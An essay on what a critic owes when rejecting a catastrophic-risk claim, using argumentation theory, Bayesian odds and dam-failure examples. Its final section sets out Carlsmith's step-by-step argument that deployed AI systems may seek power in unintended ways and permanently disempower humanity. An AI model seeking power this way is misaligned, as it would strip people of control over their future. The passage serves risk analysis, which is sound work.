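# What a critic owes when rejecting a catastrophic-risk claim

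## Burdens of proof and the several meanings of "wrong"

A hazard claim is a statement that a serious harm will happen, or has a given probability of happening, usually within a stated time. Engineers make such claims about dams and bridges; others have made them about physics experiments, food supplies and artificial intelligence. A critic of a hazard claim says that it is wrong, and so takes a position on the hazard too. The question of what reasons the critic then owes has a long history outside the study of risk. Lawyers have worked on who has to prove what in court. Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and test reasons in conversation, borrowed the lawyers' terms and then disagreed about how well they fit. Probability theory adds a way to express how much a given reason should change a forecast.

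### Burden and standard

The burden of proof is a party's duty to give enough support for its position in a dispute. The standard of proof is how much support is enough. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) combined the two in his definition, on which a burden sets the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Keeping them separate is helpful because people can agree on who has to argue and still disagree about when that person has argued enough.

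The Latin name for the burden of proof, *onus probandi*, comes from Roman law, which placed the burden on the side making the allegation. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, take this history from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A related idea is presumption. A claim with a presumption in its favour stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Rescher (2006), in *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition*, traces the idea from the ancient law of evidence through medieval disputation to the modern theory of knowledge.

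Courts in the United States use several standards of proof. In most civil cases a party needs a preponderance of the evidence, which roughly means a more convincing case than the other side's. Some civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Walton explains that the criminal standard is so strict because the law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse injustice than releasing a guilty one. A standard of proof therefore reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and the stakes can change the standard for a hazard claim too.

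"Burden of proof" also covers two duties that common-law courts separate. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) describes both. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on an issue, and a party that brings none can lose by the judge's ruling before the jury deliberates. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the case, up to the required standard, by the end of the trial. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a trial, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party to whom the law assigned it at the start.

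Walton and Macagno illustrate the second duty with a non-legal example from the American jurist J. H. Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps his money and B gets what he wants, so A bears the risk of failing to persuade M. Silence is still somewhat risky for B, because he cannot tell how little it might take to convince M.

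Godden and Walton report that Rescher found much the same pair of duties in ordinary argument. Whoever opens with a thesis has a lasting duty to support it. But once that side has produced evidence of some weight (a *prima facie* case), its argument stands provisionally, and the other side has to reply. A critic of a warning may therefore start with nothing to prove and still have to reply once the person who gave the warning presents such evidence.

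### Why "he who asserts must prove" leaves the matter open

The best-known rule for placing the burden of proof is the maxim "He who asserts must prove". It seems to place the burden on the person who gave the warning rather than on the critic, because that person spoke first and made the assertion.

But "it will not happen" is also an assertion. In a note, the philosophy paper *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* treats a negative attitude towards a proposition as a positive attitude towards its negation, and as equally in need of support. The maxim therefore applies to both parties, and it doesn't settle which of them, if either, may decline to offer support.

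Courts do not apply the maxim mechanically either. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, Walton notes, although the prosecution made the accusation. When a defendant says that an injured person's own carelessness contributed to the injury, England and some American states make the defendant prove the carelessness, while other states make the injured person prove its absence. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a section of an American textbook on evidence, lists policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities as the deciding considerations, with a default rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. Courts do not ordinarily make a party prove facts that only its opponent can know. This matters for hazards because the critic of a warning sometimes owns the installation and holds its monitoring records.

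What the second speaker commits himself to is a better guide to his burden of proof than the order of speaking. Walton distinguishes strongly opposed disputes from weakly opposed ones. In the first kind, the two sides hold contradictory theses and both carry a burden. In the second, only one side has a thesis and a burden, and the other just casts doubt on the attempts to prove it. Walton and Macagno call the first arrangement a dispute and the second a dissent. In the investment example, B is a dissenter. He wins if M stays doubtful, and he never has to show that the property will lose money. If he claims that it will, he has taken on a thesis, and M may fairly ask him why he thinks so.

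Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof*, hold that when two people take opposite standpoints, both must defend them, and the remaining question is who goes first. They compare two disputes. In one, the owner of a broken vase says "You dropped it" and, when the other person denies it, demands that he prove his innocence. The owner must go first, because the accusation upsets what the two of them had taken for granted. In the other, a speaker mentions that a friend's train leaves at ten, and the listener doubts it. Here the speaker may ask the listener to go first, because the information is routine and only the doubt upsets what they had taken for granted. A warning of catastrophe usually resembles the accusation because it asks people to give up a settled expectation, so on this reasoning the person who gives the warning should go first. The critic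 must still defend his own standpoint afterwards. Bodlović (2020) also describes the burden as an obligation to support one's position once someone challenges, rejects or contradicts it, and a denial can be challenged like any other position.

A critic might instead claim a presumption in their favor. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop with whom most modern discussion of the subject starts, thought that existing institutions and prevailing opinions enjoy one. Since most hazard claims run against prevailing opinion, this would give the critic the advantage. But Whately held that a presumption determines who bears the burden of proof, not which side is more probable, so it gives no reason by itself to think the prevailing opinion is true. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884, as Godden and Walton recount, that outside special institutions such as courts nobody has the authority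 to decide which presumptions count, and that an appeal to what most people already believe may be only an appeal to popularity.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the burden of proof in its place* that one-sided burdens of proof belong mainly to law and formal debate, which do not aim simply at the truth. Where people do aim at the truth, they say, everyone should give reasons for their claims, with a few special exceptions. This sounds too strict for daily life, where someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct normally has to give evidence, but someone who says they are extinct does not.

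*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* removes most of the conflict by separating a duty to *possess* sufficient evidence from a duty to *provide* it. Anyone who holds a view has the first duty. The second depends on the state of the discussion and can fall very unevenly, since making everyone argue for everything would waste a great deal of time. This seems the right way to read the maxim in disputes about hazards. A critic who believes the harm will not come needs grounds for that belief, even when presumption or the order of speaking excuses him from giving them for the moment.

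The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected to borrowing the burden of proof from law, calling it a "hasty transference" of legal concepts to everyday conversation. Walton and Macagno were writing partly in answer to them. The objection has some merit. A trial has to end in a verdict, so it needs a threshold for the evidence to meet. Two people discussing whether a structure is safe may have no verdict to give. Each can move a little towards the other's estimate, say from 10% to 6%, without anybody having proved anything. Walton and Macagno reply that ordinary argument shares the basic structure of a trial, because unless some issue is fixed in advance, nobody can say whether a remark is relevant. Both points can stand, since a burden of proof identifies who owes reasons for what, but it takes probabilities to say how much a reason is worth when there is no verdict.

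### A dam with a 10% chance of failing

Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and a critic says that this is wrong.

Suppose she reached her figure in two steps. She began with dams of the same type and age, of which 1 in 100 fail in a ten-year period. That 1% is her prior probability, the probability she gives the claim before counting the evidence under discussion. She then took into account the cloudy water seeping out at the foot of the dam, which may be carrying soil away from inside it. Inspections find such seepage in 55% of dams that fail within the next ten years and in 5% of dams that do not. Seepage is therefore 11 times as likely if this dam is going to fail as it is if the dam is not, and that number, 55 divided by 5, is the likelihood ratio.

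To combine the two steps it is easiest to work in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here 1/99 × 11 = 1/9. Odds of 1 to 9 are one chance in ten, which is the engineer's 10%. Counting the dams gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such dams, 100 will fail, and 55 of those show seepage. The other 9,900 will hold, and 495 of those show seepage. So 55 of the 550 dams with seepage, or one in ten, will fail.

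Her figure is thus the product of two inputs, so a critic who disputes either one can work out how much the figure would change. But a critic who says only "that's wrong" may mean that the dam will not fail, that 10% is too high, that the engineer's argument is faulty, that she has given no support for her figure, or that the figure does not justify doing anything.

### What the critic would owe under each meaning

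"The dam will not fail" is the hardest of the five to support. Nobody can sensibly mean a probability of exactly zero, so we can read it as a probability of failure of about 1 in 1,000. To get from the engineer's odds of 1 to 9 down to 1 to 999, the critic has to shift them by a factor of 111. He needs new evidence that is 111 times more probable if the dam will hold than if it will fail, or corrections to her inputs that multiply to the same effect. Such evidence may exist. For example, the owner may have already signed a contract to drain the reservoir permanently next spring. Giving evidence that the conclusion itself is false is called rebutting, and it makes the exchange a strongly opposed dispute with a burden on each side. Observing that the dam will probably hold does not help the critic, because the engineer already puts the odds of that at 9 to 1.

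A critic who says "ten per cent is too high" has a lighter burden, but he still owes some indication of how much lower the probability is and which input he would change. If he means to reassure people, he can't just deny that the probability is 10%, since that would also be true if it were 30%. If comparable dams fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same seepage brings the probability to about 1.1%. If he accepts the engineer's 1 in 100 but thinks seepage is only twice as probable in dams that are going to fail as in dams that are not, he gets about 2%. The engineer can check either of these claims, but she can't check a claim that the probability is simply "lower".

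Suppose instead that the critic has found a fault in the argument: the cloudy water comes from a spring in the hillside and never passed through the dam. This objection, called undercutting, shows that a reason does not support a conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. The critic must demonstrate the fault, perhaps with a dye test, but he does not need to make his own forecast. Once the spring explains the cloudy water, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to the engineer's initial 1%, not to zero. Correcting a fault can also raise the estimate. If her mistake was to compare a badly built dam with well-built ones, the corrected figure would be above 10%.

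The easiest complaint to defend is that the claim is unsupported. If the engineer published the figure but kept the inspection report to herself, the critic may answer that she has given nobody a reason to believe it. This is a complaint about production, and he need only describe accurately what she has and has not offered. Walton repeats Whately's advice that a disputant who sets out to prove his own side, when he could simply have insisted that his opponent had not proved hers, is like an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field. The advice is sound for a critic who only doubts the claim, but it doesn't help one who has told the town that the dam is safe, because he has already made a claim that he must prove. Showing that the engineer's claim is unsupported also does not show that it is false, and once she releases her report, the critic has to read it and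 reply to what it contains.

The last meaning concerns what to do. The critic may accept the 10% entirely and still think that it does not justify emptying the reservoir. He is then disputing the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. To support his position, he must address what the precaution costs, how bad the flood would be, and whether something cheaper would work. More geology will not meet that burden. The engineer may never have recommended emptying the reservoir, in which case he is answering a proposal she did not make. Walton and Macagno note that a discussion about what to do assigns no burden at the outset, and that a burden arises when somebody makes a proposal and others ask for its justification. A critic who says "leave it full" has made a proposal, since doing nothing can itself be a way of acting, as Walton observes of practical choices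 generally.

The practical danger is that a critic will prove one claim and take credit for a stronger one. Suppose he uses a dye test to prove at a public meeting that the seepage comes from a spring. The next day's headline is that the dam is safe, and he does not correct it. He has shown that the engineer's argument was faulty, but her own starting figure still leaves a 1% chance of failure within ten years, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000 threshold for claiming that the dam will not fail.

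## Why "unproven" does not mean "false"

A critic who has shown that a warning lacks support often goes on to say that the harm will not happen. Logicians call this step the argument from ignorance, or *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, a name that probably goes back to John Locke in 1690. It means concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Critics are prone to the first form and people who give warnings to the second. Anyone who accepted both would have to conclude that a dam nobody has examined will fail and also that it will not.

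The argument works if we add the premise that we would have evidence of the claim by now if it were true. A traveller who finds no 3:15 train in the timetable can conclude that there isn't one, because the railway lists every train it runs. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* includes complete lists like this among the exceptions to the fallacy, along with presumptions and claims that were improbable to begin with. The presumption of innocence is a different sort of exception, though, because an acquittal doesn't prove that the defendant didn't do it.

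Argumentation theorists disagree about whether missing evidence of harm can support a conclusion of safety. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) compares Douglas Walton's view with that of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, using an argument from missing evidence about the hazards of the fungicide quintozene. Walton accepts the argument as reasonable because researchers had tested the chemical. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst hold that arguments from ignorance are fallacious. The two views are closer than they seem, because if researchers ran tests that would probably have revealed a harm, the conclusion rests on those tests, and "argument from ignorance" no longer describes it very well. If nobody ran any tests, neither view gives the critic a reason to call the chemical safe.

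### Hitchens's razor and Russell's teapot

In *God Is Not Great* (2007), the journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote, "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." This rule, popular with critics and now called Hitchens's razor, is sound if "dismissed" means no longer given attention, but not if it means declared false. Suppose a stranger writes to the owner of a dam to say that it will burst, and his only reason is that he dreamed it. The owner may throw the letter away. But if he thought before it arrived that the dam had a 1% chance of failing, he should still think so afterwards, because the letter gave him no reason to raise or lower that estimate.

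If the owner then says that the dam will hold, he is making a claim of his own, and the same razor applies to it unless he has evidence. The philosopher Michael Antony made this objection about atheism, the position Hitchens wanted to defend. Critics also tend to use the razor on claims whose evidence they consider poor. An engineer who hands over an inspection report has given evidence, so a critic who finds the report weak has to say what is wrong with it.

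A better-known device for sceptics is a teapot. Russell (1952), in *Is There a God?*, asked readers to imagine someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it is too small for the most powerful telescopes to detect. Nobody could disprove this. It would still be nonsense, he wrote, for the speaker to add that nobody may therefore doubt it. His target was religious believers who expected sceptics to disprove their dogmas, so he was making a point about the burden of proof. (He wrote the essay for a London magazine, *Illustrated*, which never printed it.)

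Russell used the same teapot to make a different point in a 1958 letter, which the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes* reproduces from a later collection. He said that nobody thinks the teapot "sufficiently likely to be taken into account in practice". This is a claim about probability, and it is closer to what most readers think, since they are sure the teapot isn't there rather than merely withholding judgement.

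We doubt that Russell's teapot is orbiting the sun because people make teapots on Earth, and in 1952, when he described it, nobody had yet sent anything into orbit around the sun. The prior probability is therefore tiny, and without any evidence for the teapot it stays tiny. Failing to see the teapot through a telescope doesn't lower the probability, because Russell made it too small for telescopes to detect. A critic who compares a warning to Russell's teapot is claiming that the warning also has a tiny prior probability, and he needs a reason specific to that hazard. If the warning is that a dam will fail, he would have trouble finding one, since dams do sometimes fail.

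### What a clean inspection is worth

Absence of evidence can also change a probability, and we can calculate by how much. A second dam is of an older type, 1 in 10 of which fail within ten years. Nobody has inspected it yet, so its probability of failure is 10%. Inspectors find seepage in 80% of dams of this type that are going to fail and 5% of those that are not. An inspector visits the second dam and finds no seepage.

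Out of 1,000 such dams, 100 will fail, and inspectors will give 20 of those a clean report because they miss the seepage or there is none to see. The other 900 will hold, and 855 of those will get a clean report. So 875 dams will get clean reports, and 20 of them, or about 2.3%, will fail. The odds rule gives the same answer. A clean report is 20/95 as likely for a dam that will fail as for one that will hold, so the prior odds of 1/9 become 1/9 × 20/95, or about 1 to 43.

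Now suppose the inspector only drove along the top of the dam, and such visits find seepage at just 10% of the dams that will fail. Such visits miss 90 of the 100. If the other figures stay the same, 90 of the 945 dams with clean reports will fail, which is about 9.5%, compared with 10% if nobody visits.

Both inspectors would report "no seepage found", but that report lowers the probability of danger by nearly eight percentage points if it comes from the inspector who searched thoroughly, and by half a point if it comes from the one who drove along the top. A critic who relies on the absence of evidence therefore needs to say what people would have seen if the danger were real, and how likely they would have been to see it. Otherwise his audience can't tell how thorough the search was.

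Even the thorough inspection does not justify saying that the dam will not fail, if that means a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. A single clean report would lower the probability that far only if inspectors caught more than 99% of the dams that were going to fail. Three clean reports from the 80% inspection would also do it, if each inspector had a fresh chance of finding what the others had missed. That condition is hard to meet, because if water is escaping deep in the foundations and never reaches the surface, the third inspector to walk along the foot of the dam will miss it just as the first did.

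The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a real example of a weak search. Ministers repeated that there was no evidence of danger to people so often that the public inquiry later called the phrase a mantra. The human form of the disease takes years to produce symptoms, so doctors would have seen few or no human cases early in the epidemic whether or not the beef was dangerous. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The ministers' statement may well have been accurate for years, but during that time it was only weak evidence that beef was safe.

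The arithmetic also limits what the person giving the warning can say. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that the saboteurs were waiting for a coordinated strike. But evidence counts in favour of a claim only if its absence would have counted against it. With the older dam, a clean report lowers the probability of failure to 2.3% because a report of seepage would have raised it to 64%. Inspectors report seepage at 12.5% of these dams, and the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each report occurs, is the original 10%. If the lack of sabotage made a coordinated strike more probable, a few early acts of sabotage should have reassured Warren, and it is hard to believe that they would have.

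Some researchers give missing evidence a larger role. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to what he calls the Probabilistic View, which holds that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when one would strongly expect to find something. He argues that scientists who study the deep past rely on missing evidence even though they seldom had a good chance of finding any. He thinks the practice is warranted because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a good reason for a geologist to keep working, but it would be a poor reason to tell people who live below a dam that they are safe, since a hypothesis can be useful for research while its probability has hardly moved from 10%.

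### Undercutting and rebutting

A critic can answer a warning by pointing to missing evidence or by attacking the evidence offered for it. Either objection may prove less than the critic thinks. The distinction between undercutting an argument and rebutting its conclusion comes from the American philosopher John Pollock, who worked on defeasible reasoning. In such reasoning, the premises make a conclusion reasonable, but further information can make it unreasonable.

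Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates the difference with swans. Someone sees a number of white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Next Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's statement but gives no reason to think it is false, because an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Once Herbert's statement has been undercut, it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white, but only on the evidence of the swans seen at the start.

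Suppose someone shows that the laboratory mixed up the samples from the critic's dye test, which had traced the cloudy water to a spring. The engineer's argument from seepage is then as good as it was before the test. A critic's objection can fail in the same way as the argument he objected to, so he should expect others to check it.

Pollock also held that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. Suppose the engineer has both the report of seepage and a survey showing that the top of the dam has sunk. The spring explains only the seepage, so a critic who wants to leave the warning without support also has to defeat the argument based on the survey.

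Even rebutting evidence may not be enough for a denial. In another of Pollock's examples, two reliable people come into a windowless room. Jones says it is raining outside and Smith says it is not. Someone in the room who knows nothing else should not form a belief about the weather. Similarly, if one competent engineer says a dam will fail and another, equally competent, says it will hold, a listener with no other evidence should be undecided. The second engineer's opinion is a reason to doubt the first's, but the listener would need more evidence to reasonably believe that the dam will hold.

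These examples all involve reasoning that falls short of proof, but finding a fault in a strict proof doesn't show that its conclusion is false either. *Understanding the Strategy of Attacking Premises* (2006) begins by noting that we can't tell from a false premise in a valid argument whether the conclusion is true. Suppose someone argues that every dam built before 1950 fails within a century, that this dam was built in 1940, and that it will therefore fail by 2040. The first premise is certainly false, but the dam may still fail by 2040. The paper then defends attacking premises because people use arguments to get one another to believe things. A listener who expected the dam to fail only because of this argument no longer has a reason to expect it.

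### Doubting a premise and denying the conclusion

Andrew del Rio's *Why undermining evolutionary debunkers is not enough* (2021) shows that a critic who argues only that a claim lacks support can end up contradicting himself. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our moral judgements in a way that had nothing to do with moral truth, so any correct ones are correct by accident and we have no moral knowledge. Several of their opponents seem to reply that the claim about evolution lacks support, and they go on believing that we have moral knowledge. Del Rio allows that he may be misreading them, but he thinks the mistake is worth studying whoever makes it.

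He illustrates this with an argument about a coin toss: if the coin lands heads, the player wins; the coin lands heads; therefore the player wins. Before the toss, the player should believe the first premise and suspend judgement on the second, but it would be absurd for her also to believe that she is going to lose. He concludes that, for a short valid argument, it is irrational to suspend judgement about one premise, believe the others, and disbelieve the conclusion.

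Suppose an engineer argues that a dam will fail within ten years because its clay core has cracked. A critic agrees that the dam will fail in that time if the core has cracked, but discovers that the instrument that registered the crack was broken. If he now has no idea whether there is a crack, he may say that the engineer has not proved her case, but he can't consistently tell the town that the dam will hold.

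The rule also has a version in probabilities. Call the gap between a probability and certainty the uncertainty, so that a premise with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. For any valid argument:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. If the critic gives the first premise a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.5, that sum is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so he must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.45. If the premises are independent, the minimum rises slightly to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The probability could be higher still, because the dam might also fail for a reason unrelated to the core.

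Long arguments are an exception, as del Rio recognises. In a lottery with a million tickets, a person can believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will, because the tiny uncertainties add up. With twenty premises at 0.95 each, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the rule no longer sets a minimum probability for the conclusion. A critic of a warning with twenty steps may therefore find every step probable and still reject the conclusion. But he needs to check that the steps can go wrong separately. If they all depend on the same measurement, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the conclusion may be nearly as probable as any one of them.

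A critic of the two-step argument will probably reply that 0.5 is far too high a probability for a crack, since the only evidence for one came from a broken instrument. If he gives it 0.05 instead, the uncertainties add up to 1 and he can consistently say that the dam will hold.

Del Rio gives two examples. In the first, a scientist tells you that every star has exactly one twin, and you conclude that the number of stars is even. She then admits that she was joking. You should not now believe that the number is odd. In the second, a man called Magic Mike seals a piece of paper naming one of the four suits in an envelope and says that it names the suit of the card you are about to pick. You draw a heart, so you believe that the paper says "hearts". Then you learn that he is no magician and chose the paper at random. You should now think that the paper probably does not say "hearts", because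 the chance of a match is only 1 in 4. But you know the chance is 1 in 4 because you know how he chose the paper, which del Rio counts as rebutting evidence, whereas learning that Mike is a fraud only removed your reason to expect a match.

This answer works partly by definition. Del Rio counts a case as mere undermining only if no other source provides evidence against the premise, and few premises about dams meet that condition. Also, 0.5 can't be the right probability for every unsupported premise. Suppose three people each claim, without evidence, that the core has a single crack, but one puts it in the left third, one in the middle and one in the right. If each claim got 0.5, the probabilities would add up to 1.5, but their total can't exceed 1 because at most one of the claims is true. The critic is therefore right that an unsupported premise may deserve much less than 0.5.

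He still needs a reason for the figure he picks, and the broken instrument does not give him one. Its reading is worthless whether 1 in 20 cores crack or 10 in 20 do. If he knows that only 1 in 20 cores of this type crack, he has evidence against the premise, and he can tell the engineer where it comes from so that she can check it. He might also reason backwards, from confidence that the dam will hold to the conclusion that the core must be sound, which del Rio does not rule out, but he would then be relying on whatever made him confident about the dam. A moderately low figure would not help him much. If he puts the chance of a crack at 20%, he is still committed to at least a 15% chance that the dam will fail within ten years.

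## Rejecting a conclusion without finding the faulty step

A critic may have good reason to think that a dam will hold and still find nothing wrong with an engineer's argument that it will fail. He can then reason that if the argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, even if he can't say which. This is called Moorean rejection, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The critic rejects the argument because he finds an error somewhere in its premises easier to believe than its conclusion.

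### Moore's pencil

Sampson's *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* introduces the method with Zeno's argument that nothing moves. Its premises are that anything that moves performs infinitely many tasks, such as crossing infinitely many stretches of space, and that nothing can perform infinitely many tasks. Most people can't say which premise is false but still believe that cars move, and Sampson thinks they are right to. It is much more likely that one of two abstract premises is false than that cars don't move.

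Moore himself used the method against Bertrand Russell, who held that nobody knows for certain such things as that the object in his hand is a pencil. In *Four Forms of Scepticism*, published in 1959, Moore found four assumptions behind this view:

1. Moore does not know immediately that the object is a pencil.
2. It does not follow logically from anything he does know immediately.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, his belief must rest on an argument from analogy or induction.
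4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore agreed with the first three, but he was more certain that he knew the object was a pencil than he was of any of the four, and he thought this was rational.

Moore set a higher standard than he needed by comparing his belief with each premise separately. To reject an argument, he only had to be surer that its conclusion is false than that all its premises are true, and the premises together can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If three independent premises each have a probability of 90%, the probability that all three are true is 73%. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the conclusion is false was less sure of that than of any single premise, but surer of it than of all three together, so he can reject the argument.

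The comparison favours the critic only slightly, far less than it favoured Moore. If the premises are true then the conclusion is true, so he can't assign 73% to the premises and 80% to the conclusion being false. He must lower one or both figures, and the comparison doesn't justify staying at 80% as if he had never heard the argument.

The American philosopher Thomas Kelly examines how far such reasoning extends. His *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005) starts from David Lewis's idea that we know some things better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against them. If so, the sceptic seems bound to lose, whatever he argues. Sampson doesn't go that far, because nobody has seen every argument that a sceptic might produce. He thinks each comparison has to be made separately, based on the confidence a belief deserves, which may differ from the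 confidence somebody has in it.

In a later paper, *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011), Kelly suggests a way to tell a reasonable Moorean from a stubborn one. He proposes that whether a person is following the argument depends partly on how they would respond if the arguments and evidence were different. A critic who rejects a weak warning but would also have rejected a strong one is not following the argument, even if he happens to be right about the weak one.

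### An error somewhere

Mathematicians use a stricter version of this reasoning, *reductio ad absurdum*, when they derive a contradiction from a set of assumptions and conclude that at least one of them is false. They need no evidence against the contradiction, because it can't be true. But a dam can fail, so the critic who argues backwards from "the dam will hold" needs evidence that it will, and he can't be more certain that the engineer has made a mistake than that evidence allows.

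The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed experiment leaves the same uncertainty about where the error is. Scientists can't derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need background assumptions, for example about their instruments. Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, sets out the logic:

If the theory and the assumption are both true, we will observe P. We do not observe P, so at least one of them is false.

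Someone who wants to blame one assumption for a failed prediction needs separate grounds for trusting the others. Copernicus's opponents argued that if the Earth went round the sun, the nearer stars would appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year. They saw no shift and concluded that he was wrong, but they had mistakenly assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons, by contrast, did count against the older, Earth-centred model, because he had first convinced his contemporaries that the telescope was trustworthy.

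A critic of a warning should also notice that he is in the same position as Copernicus's opponents. They had an observation that seemed to refute Copernicus's conclusion, but their own reasoning was wrong. Suppose the critic says that if the dam were weak, last spring's flood would have broken it. He is assuming that the flood put pressure on the part that worries the engineer. If it didn't, the dam's survival is weak evidence against the warning.

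Mizrahi applies Duhem's point to intuitions. Philosophers often reject a theory because it conflicts with an intuitive judgement about an imaginary case, and he replies that the intuition might be at fault. He adds that several implications of quantum mechanics seem absurd, but no scientist treats this as conclusive evidence against it. The same reply applies to a critic whose only evidence against a catastrophe is that it sounds absurd. The critic assumes that his sense of absurdity is reliable for events of that kind, but if the event would be the first of its kind, he has had little chance to test that assumption.

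A critic can also show that an argument contains an error by using the same reasoning to prove something that everyone knows is false. The objection is that the argument "proves too much". In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, since a being that existed only in the mind would be less great. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove that the greatest conceivable island exists, so he did not need to say which of Anselm's steps had failed.

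Suppose an engineer argues that a dam will soon fail because it is made of earth, it has held back water for sixty years, and earth weakens when wet. A critic can point to all the old earth dams that are still standing. The engineer may reply that this dam is different because it has no drains. That is a premise she had left unstated, and the critic can now check it. Improving the argument in this way is often the most useful thing the objection does.

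The objection applies to reassurance as well. Arbital, a discontinued online encyclopedia about AI safety and reasoning, lists a "harmless supernova" fallacy, which covers false dichotomies and arguments from a continuum that could show anything to be safe. Someone might say that a supernova is only a very bright light, and people live with bright lights all the time. A critic who dismisses a warning because "people have always worried about new technology" should check whether he could have said the same about asbestos.

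### What the critic of a five-step argument has accepted

Suppose the engineer gives five premises that together entail that the dam will fail within ten years. The critic can't fault any of them. But he has independent evidence, perhaps a long record of similar dams, and after considering her argument he still puts the probability of failure at 1%.

The dam fails whenever all five premises are true, so the probability that they all are is at most 1%. By the rule about uncertainties in a valid argument, the five premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 0.99. The largest must be at least the average:

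0.99 ÷ 5 = 0.198

A critic who accepts that an argument's five premises entail failure, but puts the chance of failure at 1%, must give at least one premise a probability of about 80% or less. He doesn't have to know which one. But if he gives each premise 95% when asked about them in turn, the uncertainties add up to only 0.25, so he is committed to at least a 75% chance of failure and can't also hold that it is 1%.

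The 80% figure is also generous, because he can give all five premises 80% only if they almost never fail together. For example, if the same argument applied to 1,000 dams, all five premises might be true of only 10, with each premise being the only false one for 198 others. Each premise would then be true of 802 dams, or about 80%. If the premises are independent instead, the probability that all five are true is the product of their probabilities, which can be 1% or less only if at least one of them is about 40% or below.

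The 40% limit also applies whenever the critic gives each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The product of those probabilities is the probability that all the premises are true, whether or not the premises are independent.

Suppose the engineer then proves four of the premises. In the example of the 1,000 dams, those four are true of 208 dams, 10 of which will fail, so the critic's estimate rises from 1% to about 5%. He must also be about 95% sure that the remaining premise is false, so he has in effect identified the faulty step. If he had treated the premises as independent and given each a probability of 40%, his estimate would now be 40%. A critic who distrusts an argument without identifying the faulty step should at least say whether he expects one mistake or several, because that determines how much he must raise his estimate when the engineer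 proves a premise.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a critic can check step by step. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

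| Step (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
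| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and described it as highly unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new overall estimate, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about.

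A critic can use the separate figures to show which step he disputes. For the third step, Carlsmith expected fully removing unwanted power-seeking to be very difficult, but he was less sure it would be difficult to prevent in the situations systems would actually meet, and he thought testing would reveal many problems. A critic who trusts the tests more and lowers that step to 10% gets a total of about 1.3%, while one who raises it to 90% gets about 12%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses closely related claims, with separate ones about misaligned goals, power-seeking and the loss of human control, so a critic can accept the evidence for one and still reject another.

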